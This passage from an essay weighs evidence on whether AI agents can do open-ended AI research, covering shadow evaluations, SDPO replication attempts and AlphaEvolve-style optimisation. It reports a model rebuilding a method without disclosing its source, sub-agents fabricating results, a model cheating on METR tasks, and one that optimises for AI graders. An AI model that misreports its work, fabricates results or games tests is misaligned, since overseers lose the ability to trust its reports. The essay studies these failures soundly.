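Newer models scored higher, but their scores are hard to interpret because the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched for SDPO by name in its starting code and got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding it, but did not mention SDPO when describing its method. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of these attempts matched the original, so the models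 had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The test was harsh in one respect. People publish the methods that work and abandon many others, so most human researchers with one attempt and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have fallen short of SDPO as well. Without a human group given the same budget for comparison, the result shows only that these models could not match a good paper on demand. They may still be as inventive as an ordinary researcher. The result also covers a single problem. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

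### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two groups of scientists who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published them. An agent received the main question of each paper and tried to answer it, and one or two of the paper's authors graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given new data that differ from the data it has learned to handle.

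Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, full web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in mainly to patch a bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

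The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when those ideas produced bad results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

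Good researchers also get bad results, but they often learn from them that the experiment was too small or the question badly framed. The agents consulted AI reviewers many times, and the reviewers raised much of the same criticism that the human graders did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

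Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find out whether the fault lay in one model or in the software around it. Sol found better data than Opus had and, unlike Opus, spent the $3,000 in just over two days, but it otherwise failed in much the same way. Most of the money was gone by the time it began to test its chosen solution on a larger scale.

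Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These are real weaknesses, but with scores of 1 and 2, the graders' bias would have to be large for either paper to be acceptable, and anybody can check the specific complaints about hand-picked data and weak inferences. The human authors had worked for months, but this is a less serious objection because the agents did not use the time and money they had.

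Kirgis and colleagues write that they did not use Fable 5 partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. These limits may help explain Epoch AI's finding that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, unless Epoch AI had a version without them.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents in the Princeton study hid or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. Subordinate agents made up results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Epoch AI's models may have behaved differently because they were trying to raise a score, which a lucky rerun can do, rather than answer a question. Cheating has distorted other measurements too. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR could not give that model a reliable time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted its attempts at cheating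 as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention two examples. One, of three that the AI's developers submitted to a 2025 workshop, scored above the acceptance threshold. The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the other, which people had helped to prepare and defend to reviewers. This is some evidence of ability, but peer review is inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, submitting twenty gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

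### Improvements that companies have put to use

The record is much better where a program can score the result. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found the 1% saving in training time mentioned earlier, a language model proposes changes to a program, automated evaluators test them, and the search continues from the better versions (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google DeepMind (May 2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and that one of its circuits was now part of the next generation. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive, so engineers evidently would not have tried it.

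Google also has MaxKernel, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a chip. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that it made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as the human-written versions. On a broader set of fifty test tasks, the speedup was 1.58 times. The website Live in the Future gives a figure for an AlphaEvolve program that assigns jobs to Google's computers.

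| What AI improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Training of Google's language models | 1% less time |
| Assignment of jobs to Google's computers | 0.7% of the fleet's capacity, according to Live in the Future |
| Eight kernels for Google's chips | 2.32 times as fast, according to Voss |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory | Found in two days instead of months, according to Google DeepMind |
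| Post-training of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model | Several weeks of researchers' time, according to Kirgis and colleagues |

These gains are real but vary greatly in importance, and the most impressive number is not the most important. If the eight kernels take up a fifth of a system's running time, making them 2.32 times as fast makes the whole system only 1.13 times as fast. The 1% saving applies to entire training runs. But by the figure Chan and colleagues use, software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months, and at that rate a 1% saving equals two days of ordinary progress. A company would notice such savings if it found them every week, but not if it found only a few a year.

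In nearly all of these cases, people chose what to improve and wrote or approved the test that defined success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As in those cases, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents now put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June they did less work than the staff. Agents were doing more at many stages of research, but they rarely did high-level planning.

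### What mathematics adds

Models have now solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that AI can optimise but can't be original. Such a proof can require having an unusual idea, abandoning many approaches and knowing when to start again, all of which the agents in the Princeton study were bad at.

A mathematician or a program can check a proof step by step, which is not possible with a research paper. Such checks are useful both during and after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. With a perfect check, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of finding at least one correct solution. With no check, two or three of the fifty answers are probably right, but there is no way to tell which. A fairly good reviewer might pass 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. That helps, but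 only about a third of the answers that pass will be right.

The same low success rate can therefore produce famous theorems in one field and rejected papers in another. On this account, the models do have original ideas but can't reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

This matters for premise 3, that the gains will extend across domains, because much of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence is more like the research paper than the proof. For example, no one can run a peace negotiation fifty times and keep the best result. The divide also bears on premise 1, because it exists within AI research, where the speed of a kernel is easy to measure but the promise of a research direction is not.

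Gains do not carry over perfectly even between skills that are both easy to check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The three-point gap is small, so these results are better evidence for a connection between the two skills than against it. The connection looks weaker for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

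### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who all worked on the Princeton study, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, making it one of the main subjects of their new research organisation. But most tests of whether AI can do such research use tasks that are easy to verify, which in their view are the ones where progress is fastest.

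There is good evidence for a gap, but much less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring open-ended work at two different times, and the shadow evaluations cover only one summer. The little evidence available suggests that both sides are improving. Opus 4.8 wrote better papers when it reasoned at length, though they were still not good, and Owen and Bye believe that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their task. The gap could still be growing while both sides improve, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

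*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that accompanied the Princeton study, argues that agents can speed up narrow work such as making AI more efficient. It says this will not lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress, because the remaining work will limit the overall pace. Even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would bring only a small speed-up overall.

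Whether the overall speedup would be small depends on how much of the research is left to humans, as with coding at Anthropic. If humans still do a tenth of the work, making the rest a hundred times as fast makes research about nine times as fast. That is close to the case Ord considers, in which each year brings a decade's progress. People would find it hard to keep up with that pace.

Those who doubt that the gap matters think only a small share of AI research needs humans. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations, testing experiments and building software, and that much of this is software engineering. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) likewise says that coding systems have already automated a major component of the work. In a reply to a reader, Import AI's author conceded that the evidence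 is thin for big, paradigm-shifting insights but pointed out that there are relatively few of these, which might mean that most progress does not need them.

This is a serious objection, and Kirgis and colleagues accept part of it. They say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising scores that a program can measure. Epoch AI has begun to investigate this by listing more than sixty tasks in AI research and rating each from 0 to 5, by its own judgement, for how far AI now automates it. Estimating the effect on the pace of research would also require data on how long people spend on each task and which tasks delay the others.

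The gap could also close if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then train models on research much as they train them on mathematics. There is a hint of this in the Princeton study, where the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But both papers deserved to fail, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A simple and fairly cheap test would be to give AI reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

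Even a reviewer that passed might become unreliable once models were trained to satisfy it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but much worse at working out what the user wanted.
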